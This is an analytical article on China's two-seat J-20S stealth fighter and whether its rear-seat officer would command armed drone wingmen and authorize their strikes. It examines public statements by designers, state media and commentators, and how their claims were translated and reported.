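# The two-seat J-20 as an airborne command post for drone wingmen, and who authorizes their strikes

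## The two-seat J-20, its drone partners and the decisions in an air strike

The J-20S is the two-seat version of the J-20, a twin-engine stealth fighter that has flown with the air force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, since 2017. An institute in Chengdu owned by the state-run Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) designed it, and another AVIC subsidiary in the same city builds it. Chinese state media and commentators expect the second crew member to direct armed drones that fly with the aircraft. They variously call this person a pilot, an operator or a weapons officer; here, "rear-seat officer" covers all three. Directing a drone can include many tasks, and only some of them involve deciding whether it may fire.

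AVIC first showed the two-seat J-20 on 8 January 2021, as a computer image in a promotional video for the tenth anniversary of the J-20's maiden flight. The video showed four two-seaters flying in formation, but AVIC gave no details, as Dominguez reported in *AVIC releases CGI of twin-seat J-20 fighter aircraft*. Photographs of a real prototype taxiing in yellow primer appeared on 28 October that year. A picture of it taking off appeared on 5 November, apparently still without a radar, according to Dominguez and Rupprecht in *Image emerges of CAIG's two-seat J-20 prototype in flight*. Official confirmation came in November 2024 with a half-scale model at the Zhuhai airshow, which Kadidal described in *Two-seat J-20 emerges as potential combat C2 aircraft*. On 3 September 2025, a J-20S flew at the head of a formation in a parade over Beijing. A PLA general had promised that all the equipment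 in the parade would be in active service, as Aita (2025) notes in *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power as Observed at Its Military*, a commentary for Japan's defence research institute.

AVIC describes the J-20S as a multirole fighter, although it is named like a trainer. Dominguez and Rupprecht pointed out that the Chinese air force usually adds an S to the names of trainers, and that a combat version would more likely have been called the J-20B.

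### What the second seat is for

The simplest reason to put a second seat in a fighter is training, since an instructor can fly along. The other traditional reason is to divide work that would be too much for one person. The Naval History and Heritage Command lists the crew of the US Navy's F-14 as "Pilot and Radar Intercept Officer", and the officer worked the radar while the pilot flew.

The job is broader in the American F-15E, a two-seat strike fighter. The weapon systems officer in the back seat watches for threats, selects targets and guides weapons onto them, using four screens that show radar, infrared and electronic-warfare information. The pilot can fight other aircraft while this officer finds the ground target, according to Air Combat Command's *F-15E STRIKE EAGLE* (2025). The back-seater in China's J-16, a larger and older two-seater without the J-20's stealth, began in much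 the same role.

Controlling drones adds to a crew's workload. Rick Joe (2021), in *殲-20最新發展*, the Chinese translation of an essay he published in The Diplomat in October 2020, before anyone had photographed a two-seat J-20 prototype, argued that sensor fusion and artificial intelligence will help pilots, but that the number of people on board still limits how many jobs an aircraft can do and how many snap decisions its crew can make. He guessed that a two-seat J-20 might be used for battle management, which means keeping track of the whole fight through other aircraft's sensors, and for controlling drones, which means giving them orders and supervising how they carry them out. Heavy jamming would make long-distance control unreliable, so the controller ought to be in the same airspace, within line of sight of the drones.

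Two PLA academics, Wang Danjing and Liu Ying, reached a similar view around 2021. They preferred pairing a two-seater that controls the drones with a single-seater that stands guard and attacks. Joshua Campbell, an F-15E weapon systems officer who spent a year at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, quotes them in TWZ's *USAF Should Look At China's Future Multi-Crew Fighter Model For F-15EX*.

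None of this makes a second seat necessary. Joe thought the single-seat J-20 could also control drones, up to a point. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft* reports that, according to US Air Force officials, one F-22 pilot could comfortably direct up to six drones in tests. The rear cockpit is therefore consistent with a drone-command role but doesn't prove it, since a trainer or a jamming aircraft could also use a second seat.

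The drones are usually "loyal wingmen", which fly with a crewed fighter and take tasks from it. The wider practice of crewed aircraft and drones carrying out a mission together is called crewed-uncrewed teaming. A loyal wingman's tasks need not involve firing weapons. For the Chinese FH-97A, Aita lists reconnaissance, acting as a decoy, pointing out targets for others, electronic warfare and attacks on air defences. The FH-97A was a display model for years, but by December 2026 there were pictures of one taking off from a runway, which Newdick (2026) discusses in *China's FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft*. The partner that sources most often name for the J-20 is the GJ-11, a stealthy flying-wing attack drone. Beijing has publicised the GJ-11's teaming with both the J-16 and the J-20, as Newdick (2026) reports in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth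 UCAV*.

### Six decisions in one strike

The vague part of that definition is "takes tasks from". Suppose a J-20S leads three armed drones against a mobile air-defence radar on a coast. Before a missile hits the radar, people or software have to make most of the following decisions, and at least one stays open until the end.

1. Setting the mission. Somebody decides that this radar has to go, tonight, and that these four aircraft will do it. In most air forces that is the work of a headquarters on the ground, hours before take-off.
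2. Choosing the search area. The radar moves, so the drones need a stretch of coast to search and a border they may not cross. The larger the area, the more likely they are to find something else.
3. Identifying the target. One drone picks up a signal. It could come from the radar, from a decoy transmitter or from a civilian airport, and either a person or a program has to judge which.
4. Target assignment. This is the choice of which aircraft or drone attacks which target. One drone might get the radar, another the job of jamming it, while the last holds back in case the first misses.
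5. Strike authorization. This is the decision that a drone may release a weapon at this particular transmitter. It brings in matters that target assignment can ignore, such as who lives next door and what the rules of engagement allow.
6. Calling the attack off. Perhaps the signal turns out to be the airport after all. Until the drone fires, a cancel order is enough, provided that it gets through. Afterwards everything depends on whether the missile has a radio link of its own, and many do not.

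The order of decisions can change. Before take-off, a headquarters might authorize strikes on any radar of a certain type inside the search area. The rear-seat officer would then assign drones to targets during the flight but would not decide whether to shoot. Alternatively, the drones could assign targets among themselves and leave the officer only to approve the strikes, or the officer might only be able to cancel them. A journalist could accurately write that the officer "commands" the drones in all of these cases, even though the officer makes different decisions in each.

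Existing jobs already divide the decisions in this way. Campbell compares the J-16's back-seater with an American forward air controller who works from an aircraft. The American can propose and mark targets, keep aircraft out of each other's way and authorize airstrikes, including strikes by other pilots. Campbell's account of the Chinese officer relies on a January 2024 article in Ta Kung Pao, a state-owned Hong Kong outlet, which describes the "weapon controller" growing into an "air mission commanding officer" who oversees air-to-surface weapons, passes on intelligence, issues directives and coordinates drones. Campbell lists authorizing strikes only among the American's duties. This is weak evidence that the Chinese officer lacks that power, because the comparison is meant to show that the American mostly supports ground troops while the Chinese officer works in contested airspace. Issuing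 directives could include giving permission to fire, or it could mean passing on permission that a general gave earlier.

In November 2026 the commentator Wang Mingliang said on state television that the J-20S's rear-seat officer can help "assign targets", according to Li (2026), in *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth*. This remark covers target assignment, but not who has to approve the shot or whether anyone in the aircraft can stop it.

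### In, on and outside the loop

Writers on military drones usually describe human control with three phrases. Just the moment of authorizing the radar strike can illustrate all three.

With a human in the loop, a person controls each action. The drone finds the transmitter, sends its data to the J-20S and waits. It fires only if the rear-seat officer approves, so it holds fire if no answer comes.

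With a human on the loop, a person supervises the drone and can intervene. The drone might report that it has found the radar and will attack in twenty seconds. The officer may be looking at exactly the same screen as in the previous arrangement, but the attack now goes ahead unless the officer stops it, instead of waiting for approval. PLA writers call something close to this "command by intervention".

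With the human outside the loop, the drone acts without approval or supervision. Before take-off, people set the mission and load the search area, a time window and a description of the radar's signal. If the drone finds a match, it attacks, although no person has looked at that particular transmitter and decided whether to strike it.

The difference matters most under jamming, which a radar's defenders will probably try. If the link fails with a human in the loop, the drones cannot attack. With a human on the loop, the software determines whether the drones hold fire when they lose contact or carry on without human supervision. Joe's argument for a controller within line of sight partly addresses this problem, because a fighter close behind the drones is more likely to keep the link than a ground station far away. The J-20S could therefore help keep a person involved, but it could equally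 be used to get drones to the right place and then leave them to operate on their own.

The phrases also do not identify the human, who may be the rear-seat officer or a commander on the ground using that officer as a relay. They apply to one decision at a time, so calling a whole drone "autonomous" or "human-controlled" obscures differences between its decisions. For example, a drone might choose its own route with nobody watching, suggest an identification for a person to check, and still need a person's approval before it fires.

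Commentators often blur the distinction between drones that fly autonomously and drones that decide when to fire. Wu Peixin, an aviation industry observer, told China Daily in September 2025 that pilots of stealth jets can guide a group of strike drones to launch missiles, but also that the drones will detect enemy signals, plot a route through the defences "autonomously" and destroy the targets, as Zhao (2025) reports in *All types of fifth-generation combat planes displayed at V-Day parade*. Both statements could be true if the drones fly themselves and a human decides when to fire. Wu did not say this, so readers can interpret the answer either way.

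### How much weight a Chinese source carries

Designers speaking on the record are the best public source on what the aircraft can do, because they know what equipment the rear cockpit contains. However, they also have an aircraft to promote, and they do not write the rules for using weapons. Even if a designer says that the officer can send a drone an attack order, the air force may reserve the use of that function for someone else.

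AVIC display texts and statements by its spokesman come next. The company has presumably approved the wording, so they count for more than a remark in a studio, but they tend to be short and commit AVIC to very little. At the 2024 airshow, AVIC spokesman Wu Jiwei said that the J-20S "can team up with unmanned planes in air combat" (quoted in The Aviationist, 2024). That is compatible with any division of the six decisions, including one in which the rear-seat officer makes none.

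On the question of who may fire, PLA Daily deserves more attention than either. It is the armed forces' official newspaper, and officers write in it about how units should work. But a signed essay there is still one officer's opinion, a training story is partly meant to raise morale, and neither is an order.

State television footage of a drone beside a fighter is evidence that the two flew together, if the footage is real. The narration is much weaker evidence. Joe warned that Chinese television and newspapers almost never get first-hand information on the development of important weapons and usually know no more than the public does. He gave the two-seat J-20 as an example. In 2019 a state television programme cited the chief designer's earlier remark that the J-20 could be customised, then speculated about a two-seater as a tactical bomber or a jamming aircraft. Janes reported that the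 Global Times, a state-run newspaper, then quoted the designer and the programme's commentator together. The prediction of a two-seater was correct, but that does not show that the programme's makers had inside knowledge, since fans had been drawing such aircraft for years.

Commentators quoted by state media rank last as sources, though they vary a lot. Chan, in the South China Morning Post, identified Wang Mingliang as a researcher at the PLA Air Force Command College, so his choice of words may reflect what the air force teaches. Fu Qianshao, who spent decades with the air force, was more cautious. Talking about the J-20S around the 2025 parade, he began one sentence "If it does have the ability to command loyal wingmen", as quoted in DefenseMirror's *China Debuts "World's First" Twin Seater Stealth Jet, J-20S*. The "if" suggests he had not been briefed on that capability, although secrecy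 could also explain it.

Such hedges are usually dropped when the claims are repeated. Fu told China Daily that the J-20S was "likely to be tasked with" electronic warfare or guiding drones onto targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that China Daily had "acknowledged" that the second aviator does both. The same article attributed Wu Peixin's forecast about autonomous drones to Chinese state media. An American reader would reasonably have taken both for official statements.

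According to the Global Times account of the November 2026 broadcast, the rear-seat officer can "manage" drone formations, coordinate battlefield information and plan missions against land and sea targets. A day later, the Chinese news portal 中华网 published nearly the same sentence in *双座隐身战机歼-20S有多强 拓展未来空战模式* (2026). These count as one account, so the repetition adds no independent support. The Chinese version differs in one verb, using 指挥 ("command") where the English has "manage".

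## The chief designer's 2021 remark and the 2022 state television programme

Commentators were saying that the rear-seat officer would control drones long before the 2026 broadcast. Some of them relied on a remark by Yang Wei, the J-20's chief designer, who told reporters in 2021 that a two-seat version would not be a trainer. In 2022, a commentator on state television described the officer ordering drones to attack. Yang knows the aircraft better than anyone else quoted on the subject, but later writers read much more into his remark than he said.

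### "Certainly not a trainer"

Yang made the remark at the Zhuhai airshow in autumn 2021, a few weeks before photographs of the prototype appeared. A reporter had asked about a two-seat J-20, and Yang answered with a joke, which the Shanghai news magazine Xinmin Weekly printed in Chinese that November. He first asked whether a two-seater existed. If one did, he said, it was certainly not a trainer (一定不是教练机), and its makers were certainly developing it to upgrade equipment (装备提升).

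The last phrase means "equipment improvement" or "equipment upgrade". 装备 is the ordinary military word for weapons and gear, so Yang could have meant a better J-20, or an aircraft that gave the air force something it lacked. In the quoted answer he did not confirm that the aircraft existed, mention drones, or describe what the second crew member would do.

The remark still makes it unlikely that the J-20S is mainly a trainer, despite the S in its name. The writer for Xinmin Weekly thought this obvious, because a stealth fighter costs far too much to use for lessons that pilots can have in the JL-10, a jet trainer. Crews can also learn in a combat aircraft. When the first pictures came out in October 2021, Tyler Rogoway wrote in *This Is Our First Look At A Two-Seat Variant Of China’s J-20*, on the American website The War Zone (now TWZ), that a second seat would give crews useful tactical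 training even without a full set of controls in the back.

Yang returned to Zhuhai for a press conference on 7 November 2022, where he promised further upgrades to the J-20, including artificial intelligence and "cognitive technologies", so that it would perform at its best in a combat system (Liu and Fan, 2022, *China's J-20 fighter jet to keep receiving upgrades*). Chinese military writers use "system" for the whole network of aircraft, sensors and weapons in a fight. That network could include drones, but also radar aircraft and ground stations, and the promise applies equally to the single-seat and two-seat J-20.

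### People and machines in Yang's 2020 article

Yang had discussed uncrewed aircraft in print a year before the joke. *Development of future fighters* (Yang, 2020), a perspective article for a Chinese aeronautics journal, considered how a fighter's autonomy relates to teamwork between human and machine, and how crewed aircraft relate to uncrewed ones. Both questions bear on drone command. In *战斗机进入“智能为王”时代,权威专家眼中的未来战机什么样?*, 章 (2020), a reporter for the Chinese edition of the Global Times, gave a fairly full account of the article.

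The article starts from the American fighter pilot John Boyd's description of combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster tends to win. Yang distinguished three eras of this loop. In the first, manoeuvrability mattered most. In the second, the advantage went to whoever had better information and could deny it to the enemy. For example, Turkey's old F-4E could beat a much more agile Su-27 beyond visual range once it had a modern radar and cockpit displays. Artificial intelligence brings in the third era, which Yang called "OODA 3.0", after the initials of Boyd's four steps.

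Strike authorization belongs to the "decide" step. Artificial intelligence could speed up that step by giving the crew a clearer picture, or it could make the decision itself. These outcomes would be very different for the person in the back seat, and Yang does not seem to have chosen between them. According to Zhang (章), he reached no definite conclusion about future fighters and did not discuss the development of Chinese ones. The article is therefore not evidence of what the J-20S's crew will do.

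Secondhand reports of Yang's views offer support for both human decision-making and greater automation. EurAsian Times' *China's 'Sniping' J-20 Jets, A.I. Enabled AWACS* connects the article with a passage about pilots needing "sharp analysis and sound decision-making" to use all the information their aircraft collect. That keeps a person at the "decide" step, but it is unclear whether the words are Yang's own, and they concern pilots using their aircraft's sensors and don't mention drones. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *China 6th-gen stealth fighter to have artificial intelligence* (2020) summarises a Global Times report that cited Yang. In that summary, the future fighter joins a network, draws a live picture of the battle, creates attack routes and passes on target information. Software would do some of the planning that crews do now, but the fighter could still need a person's permission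 to shoot.

Only three of Yang's 45 references are Chinese. Most of the others are American, and they include the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, a paper on how to measure a drone's autonomy, and a study of artificial intelligence flying combat drones in simulated air battles. He clearly knew that the Americans were arguing about how much to leave to the machine, though citing the directive doesn't mean he agreed with it.

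Yang was a little more direct in an earlier interview, which survives in English as a rough translation on a defence forum (Henri K., *J-20 Chief Engineer Talks NextGen Hunter*). He said that artificial intelligence has two purposes, to help the pilot or to replace the pilot. He would not dwell on the choice between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and expected the combined intelligence of human and machine to keep bringing gains "for a certain future period". If the translation is right, Yang saw a role for people but did not say it would be permanent.

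### How drones became the "almost certain" role

The idea of using the two-seat J-20 to command drones predates Yang's remark. Tate, in *China may be developing first two-seat stealth combat aircraft*, reports that in January 2019 the Global Times suggested it could be a tactical bomber, an electronic-warfare aircraft or a carrier strike aircraft, a list that did not include drone command. Two years later, after AVIC's anniversary video, Liu (2021) wrote in the same newspaper, in *Chinese J-20 twin seat variant and indigenously engined stealth fighters spotted*, that the two-seater could be used for electronic warfare, command of wingman drones or bombing. Nothing in the computer-generated video favoured drone command over the other two roles.

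In April 2021, months before Yang spoke at Zhuhai, a writer in Ordnance Industry Science Technology, a Chinese military magazine, put jamming ahead of drone control. According to South China Morning Post's *Why two heads would be better than one for China's Mighty Dragon* (2021), the front pilot would fly and the one behind would run the jamming equipment. The second crew member "could also" control drones, which might act as bait, gather intelligence or attack air defences.

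After the chief designer's remark and the appearance of the prototype, the writer for Xinmin Weekly asked what the "equipment improvement" might be. The article answered with the drone-controller idea, which it credited to a foreign outlet, The War Zone, adding that Chinese military commentators had posted similar analyses online. Rogoway, writing in The War Zone, had imagined the second person as a "mission commander" of sorts, but he was guessing from blurry pictures that he could not yet vouch for. He also thought that an extra crew member might partly make up for any Chinese lag in drone autonomy.

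By 2022 the guess had become a firmer prediction. Another article in Ordnance Industry Science Technology started from Yang's statement that the aircraft was not simply a trainer and concluded that "its major role then will almost certainly be to coordinate with drones". The quotation comes from the South China Morning Post's *Could drone pairing be the future for China's twin-seater J-20 fighter?*. The article listed coordinated reconnaissance, strike and command as missions, and said the J-20 could act as "commander of the drone swarm".

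That argument assumes, reasonably but without saying so, that if the aircraft is not a trainer, its second crew member must have a combat job. It also leaves unstated the assumption that working with drones is the only combat job that would justify the seat, which is much harder to defend, since the magazine's own writers kept proposing others.

The writer for Xinmin Weekly tried hardest to rule out bombing, arguing that China already had the J-16 for attacking land and sea targets and that turning a stealth fighter into another "bomb truck" would be extravagant. Hanging a large load of weapons outside the J-20 would also make it less agile and easier to see on radar. These are good reasons not to build a stealthy copy of the J-16, but they don't rule out a J-20 that carries a few guided weapons internally to a target the J-16 could not safely approach. In 2019 Tate noted that the US Defense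 Intelligence Agency had just said China was developing a medium-range stealth bomber, that nobody had identified such a programme, and that a J-20 bomber might explain the assessment. Even the Xinmin Weekly writer included better ground attack among the two-seater's aims, though the writer considered drone command more important. By 2026 state television was listing land and sea missions among those the rear-seat officer could plan.

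Electronic warfare is a stronger rival explanation for the second seat, and nobody in this debate gave a reason to exclude it. The magazine's April 2021 article called it "a piece of cake" for the J-20, because the aircraft has plenty of electrical power, a capable radar and integrated avionics. South China Morning Post's *Could China's twin-seat stealth fighter become a weapon in information warfare?* reports that the August 2022 edition again described one pilot flying and the other jamming, in nearly the same words. Within a single year, the magazine published both the claim that the J-20S was almost certainly for drones and the claim that its rear-seat pilot would be responsible for jamming.

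The August edition also proposed a small early-warning aircraft and a fast reconnaissance aircraft. Akhil Kadidal of Janes told the newspaper that the J-20 had limited room inside for early-warning equipment and would probably need an external pod, which no photograph had shown. He still thought the upgrade was possible and expected the J-20 to eventually gain both jamming and early-warning capabilities.

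The same officer could also perform more than one role, such as jamming a radar and sending a drone to attack it. This weakens any argument that picks one role by eliminating the rest. An officer who is busy jamming would also have less attention for checking whether the drone has identified the right transmitter, and would be tempted to let it attack without that check.

A Global Times report, quoted in Osborn's *Chinese Newspaper Speculates that J-20 Fighter Could Operate with Unmanned Drones*, suggested that a second crew member could operate the drones, and that data collected from that seat could train artificial intelligence which "could eventually replace the second pilot". Osborn also writes that, according to the newspaper, the PLA Air Force is experimenting with such teaming, which is a much stronger claim than his headline makes. If the speculation about replacement is right, software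 would one day make the officer's decisions, and the second seat would serve partly to train it.

So Yang's remark is decent evidence for a combat role, but very weak evidence for one involving drones. In 2024, AVIC described the aircraft as a possible tactical command-and-control platform, which suggests the commentators were at least partly right, though they had not learned this from Yang's joke.

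### The programme of 12 October 2022

State broadcaster CCTV discussed the subject in Military Technology, a programme aired on 12 October 2022. The fullest English account is the South China Morning Post's *Drones to become ‘loyal wingmen’ for China’s advanced J-20 stealth fighter jets*. Wei Dongxu, a Beijing-based defence commentator, told CCTV that drones would replace crewed stealth aircraft in "door-breaching" assaults, the first attacks that open a way through an enemy's defences. Crewed fighters and stealthy drones would form one squadron, joined by a data link. He said the back-seat pilot "will give orders" to the loyal wingmen to attack, so that the pilot in front would only have to fly the aircraft.

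Wei went well beyond anything Yang had said by putting a particular person in charge of communicating with the drones and including attacks among the things that person would order. But he was describing "tomorrow's battlefield", in the future tense, and was a commentator with no stated part in the programme. In its summary line, the newspaper nevertheless reported that CCTV had confirmed the two-seater exists to make room for a "weapons officer".

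The title "weapons officer" does not appear in any of the quoted speech. Wei's term, in the newspaper's English, is "back-seat pilot". The quotation marks around "weapons officer" could mean that a CCTV narrator used the phrase, but the newspaper names no speaker and gives no Chinese original, so it is safer to treat the words as the newspaper's. The distinction matters because a reader who knows the F-15E will take a "weapons officer" to be someone who selects targets and guides weapons, and so may credit the Chinese officer with powers that Wei did not describe.

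Wei's sentence also appears only in English, so "give orders" has the same problem. The original verb might be 指挥, which can mean directing a whole formation generally, or 下令, which means issuing an order but does not specify what the order contains.

Wei's sentence fits several ways of authorizing a strike. In the earlier example, three drones are searching for a mobile radar on the coast. The rear-seat officer might order one of them to attack the transmitter it has just found. If nobody else needs to approve, that order both assigns the target and authorizes the strike. The officer might instead order all three to begin their attack, and leave them to find the radar and divide up the work. A person has then ordered an attack without choosing or looking at a target, and the human is outside the loop for the strike on that particular transmitter. Or the officer might only be relaying an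 order from headquarters.

| Decision | What Wei's quoted words cover |
|---|---|
| Setting the mission | He describes a type of mission, breaching defences, but not who orders it |
| Choosing the search area | Nothing |
| Identifying the target | Nothing about who or what checks it |
| Target assignment | Possibly, if the order to attack names a target and a drone |
| Strike authorization | Possibly, if the officer needs no approval from higher command |
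| Calling the attack off | Nothing |

Most people would probably understand an order to attack in the first sense, in which the officer picks a target and sends a drone at it. But Wei didn't say that the drones must wait for the order, or what they would do if jamming cut the link.

The other two experts in the newspaper's account add little about control of the drones. Song Zhongping, a commentator and former PLA instructor, took the CCTV footage as a sign that China was building the two-seat J-20 to try out the concept behind Next Generation Air Dominance, an American programme to pair a new fighter with drones. He expected other drones besides the GJ-11 to join the J-20, and other two-seat aircraft to use the same tactic. Footage can be poor evidence for such a conclusion. Meier notes in *Chinese two-seat J-20 fighter jet controlling three GJ-11 stealth drones* that the pictures Chinese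 media published of a two-seat J-20 flying with three GJ-11s were computer-generated. Such images can illustrate what someone would like the aircraft to do without showing that it can command drones.

Ge Lide, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University, had the best institutional standing of the three, but his quoted remarks are about the GJ-11's airframe and don't address who commands whom. He said the aircraft is compact enough to take off from runways and ships' decks, and that its internal missile bay helps it hide from radar. The bay also limits how many weapons it can carry, but he thought precision could compensate.

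CCTV then listed small, self-navigating "smart" munitions for the wingmen, including the 850-gram CH-817 and the two-kilogram Feihong-901. In the published quotations, neither Wei nor Ge discussed whether anyone could call off such a weapon after a drone released it.

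## The 2024 airshow: the manufacturer's description and the "loyal wingman" commander

AVIC gave its first official description of the J-20S at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024, three years after Yang Wei joked there that a two-seater would not be a trainer. The company said the aircraft was capable of tactical command and control and could fight alongside drones, but did not say that it would command them. Commentators immediately inferred that it would. One of them, Zhang Xuefeng, also explained why a stealth fighter should have a second seat.

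### A half-size model and a few lines of text

AVIC displayed a half-scale model of the J-20S beside a model of the J-35A, another Chinese stealth fighter, and full-size mock-ups of two air-to-air missiles. The Aviationist noted that none of the J-20S prototypes came to Zhuhai, although AVIC had reportedly built four by then. A model can confirm that the aircraft has two seats, but not what is on the rear screens or whether the aircraft has a radio link that can carry an order to fire. The evidence about drones therefore comes entirely from the wording used to describe the aircraft.

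Fan Wei (樊巍) saw the model on 9 November, three days before the show opened, and published the description in the Chinese edition of the Global Times. The newspaper's English version, *China debuts scale model of J-20S, world's 1st two-seat 5th generation fighter* (2024), credits the information to AVIC. Zhao's China Daily report, *Twin-seat J-20S stealth fighter to be unveiled* (2024), gives much the same list and attributes it to AVIC's spokesman Wu Jiwei.

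| Chinese wording | Literal meaning | Global Times in English | Zhao in China Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 态势感知 | situational awareness | "situational awareness" | "battlefield situational awareness" |
| 电子干扰 | electronic jamming | "electronic disruption" | "electronic jamming" |
| 战术指挥控制 | tactical command and control | "tactical command and control" | "tactical command and control operations" |
| 有人、无人机的协同作战 | crewed aircraft and drones fighting in coordination | "manned and unmanned collaborative combat" | "team up with unmanned planes in air combat" |

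"Electronic disruption" is a vaguer translation of the ordinary Chinese term for jamming. Kadidal copied the phrase into his report for Janes, where an English reader could miss that AVIC was advertising an aircraft that was better at jamming. Jamming is the main rival to drone command as an explanation for the second seat.

The last line of the table matters more. Its Chinese verb, 协同, means to cooperate or coordinate, and does not put either the crewed aircraft or the drones in charge. The word for command, 指挥, comes one phrase earlier, in "tactical command and control", but AVIC did not say what the J-20S would command. It could just as well be a group of single-seat J-20s as drones. China Daily's "in air combat" is also narrower than the Chinese, which would cover an attack on a coastal radar.

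The Chinese text describes the J-20S as better than the J-20 at the first three things and "also" able to fight alongside drones. It's unclear whether the single-seater has that ability too. AVIC did not mention the second crew member's job or say who makes any of the six decisions in a strike.

Song Zhongping went further than AVIC in the China Daily article. He cited AVIC's introduction as evidence that the J-20S has good situational awareness, and concluded that it could act as a small early-warning aircraft. He added that it "can also guide drones to carry out strikes against targets". The last claim seems to be his own, since AVIC's description mentions precision strikes and drones but never strikes by drones. The Aviationist then quoted both Song and AVIC's spokesman, attributing the quotations to what it called a press release in an announcement by China's defence ministry. The quotations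 match Zhao's article word for word, so this is the same account, but the attribution makes a commentator's opinion look official.

In the same China Daily article, Fu Qianshao gave reasons for the rear seat unrelated to drones. The rear cockpit could hold backup flight controls in case the main system failed or the pilot was hurt. A separate weapons operator could also make better use of precision-guided weapons and connect with airborne early-warning and control aircraft, the large radar planes from which officers direct many fighters. If the J-20S has such a connection, an officer on the radar plane could approve a drone's strike, and the rear-seat officer could just relay the approval.

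### Zhang Xuefeng's case against a second seat, and for it

Zhang, whom the Global Times introduced as a military expert, started with the reasons not to build a two-seat stealth fighter. Older fighters had two-seat versions because pilots needed training and because, with poor automation, they needed help to search with the radar and fire missiles. Fan gave the example of the J-10S, which flies and fights about as well as the single-seat J-10, so the air force can use it for training in peacetime and for air combat or ground attack in war.

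Both reasons have weakened for fifth-generation fighters, stealthy aircraft such as the F-22 and the J-20. Pilots can now learn a new aircraft in realistic simulators, and better automation makes it easier to fly and fight alone.

Adding a second seat has meanwhile become harder. It requires a larger canopy, which Zhang pointed out complicates the design of an aircraft that must also be very stealthy and capable of supersonic cruise, or flying faster than sound for long periods without afterburners. The canopy is part of the aircraft's outer shape, which affects how it reflects radar and how much drag it creates. According to Zhang, the Americans considered a two-seat fifth-generation fighter after developing the F-22 but dropped the idea, partly because of the cost.

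He thought drones had changed this calculation. A modern fighter collects a lot of data and shares it over a network, and a second person could process that data and command other aircraft flying alongside. Zhang expected automatic data processing and artificial intelligence to support this person. Loyal wingmen strengthened the case for a second person, because some could carry sensors ahead of the fighter and others could carry weapons, and someone would have to direct them all.

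The argument is sensible, but automation could remove this reason for a second crew member as it removed the old ones. Software that can handle radar searches and missile attacks might also learn to sort the data and manage the drones. Zhang could reply that each extra drone adds work, so the job may grow faster than the software improves. Whether it does depends on how many drones one person can supervise, and he offered no figures. The Aviationist called it "simply unthinkable" that one pilot could manage drones, act as an airborne command post and fly the assigned mission. This is hard to reconcile with the American tests in which a lone F-22 pilot directed up to six drones, unless those tests left out most of the pilot's other work.

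Part of Zhang's argument was reversed in translation. The English Global Times article has him saying that two-seaters allowed a second pilot "to manage complex operations such as radar detection and missile attack". He was talking about earlier generations, and the Chinese version makes clear that he thought better automation had reduced the need for a second pilot to do this work. Kadidal used the phrase to describe what the J-20S's second crew member would do. Anyone relying on Janes would therefore think that a Chinese expert had put the rear-seat officer in charge of missile attacks, when Zhang had cited that job as one that no longer requires a second person in a modern fighter.

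### The number 10 and the goal-scorers

Zhang compared the J-20S to a number 10 in football, traditionally the playmaker, who scores some goals and creates chances for others. He said the crewed jet, with good use of its information systems, could break through defences itself and also direct the attack and provide the "assists" from which drones "score". The comparison appears only in the Chinese article.

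Zhang's comparison to an assist, the last pass before a goal, implies that the drone releases the weapon. The J-20S finds the target, perhaps by locating the coastal radar with its own sensors, and sends the drone towards it. The J-20S can also fire its own weapons.

The football comparison is less helpful on who authorizes the strike. A playmaker has no say after passing the ball, and the striker decides whether to shoot, so taken literally, the comparison would leave strike authorization to the drone. Zhang almost certainly didn't mean it that literally, and he also used the verb 指挥 ("command") for the crewed aircraft's role in the attack. Commanding an attack most naturally includes assigning targets. It may also include giving permission to fire, but he did not say so, and he did not discuss who identifies the target or calls off the attack.

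Zhang was also careful about whether the J-20S could do any of this. When Fan asked if it could command loyal wingmen, he answered that, judging by the direction of aviation technology in China and abroad, it "may" come to have the ability (或将具备). He did not claim to know what AVIC had installed. Later in the article he went further, saying he thought the J-20S could command drones in combat, but he immediately added that every country was still exploring how crewed aircraft and drones should coordinate and how to get the most out of them. He called the two-seater a pioneering "attempt".

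The English article shortens this to the J-20S "has potential" as a command aircraft for drones. This fairly summarizes his caution about the aircraft but omits his admission that nobody had settled how the teaming should work. If air forces were still exploring that in 2024, the PLA may not have had a fixed rule about who in the formation approves a strike.

### What the drone's developer said

Both versions of the article also quote an unnamed drone developer about the previous airshow, in 2022. The Chinese version describes the speaker as someone involved in developing one of several drones on display that could serve as loyal wingmen. The English version attributes the statement to the developer of the FH-97A.

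The developer described a loyal wingman as a sensor, an ammunition depot and an intelligent assistant for the pilot. It lets the pilot see and shoot farther. When many fly together, each collects information about its own part of the fight, and the drones filter and combine this into a wider picture that helps the pilot make decisions. The pilot moves out of the most dangerous and stressful part of the battle and becomes more like the commander of a formation.

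This is the clearest statement from the 2024 coverage that a person decides something, though the developer did not specify what. The decision could be which target to attack, whether to fire, or only where to send the drones next. The description of the filtering reveals more about how much control the pilot has. If one drone classifies the signal on the coast as a military radar, and the software discards the readings that pointed to a civilian airport, the pilot might personally approve the strike and still have no real chance to catch the mistake. The drones would already have done most of the target identification.

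The developer, who had a drone to promote, was speaking two years before AVIC acknowledged the J-20S. The developer referred to "the pilot", not a second crew member, so the remarks would apply equally well to a single-seat fighter.

### The FH-97A takes off

Feihong, a subsidiary of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, makes the FH-97A. Newdick traces its design to the FH-97, a model shown in 2021 that closely resembled the American XQ-58A Valkyrie drone. The FH-97A of 2022 had air intakes on its sides and looked more like Boeing Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, and its designers presented it as better suited to fighting other aircraft. The full-size FH-97A shown at Zhuhai in 2024 largely returned to the 2021 shape. Newdick suggests that Feihong may have wanted a more mature design or a cheaper aircraft that an air force could accept losing.

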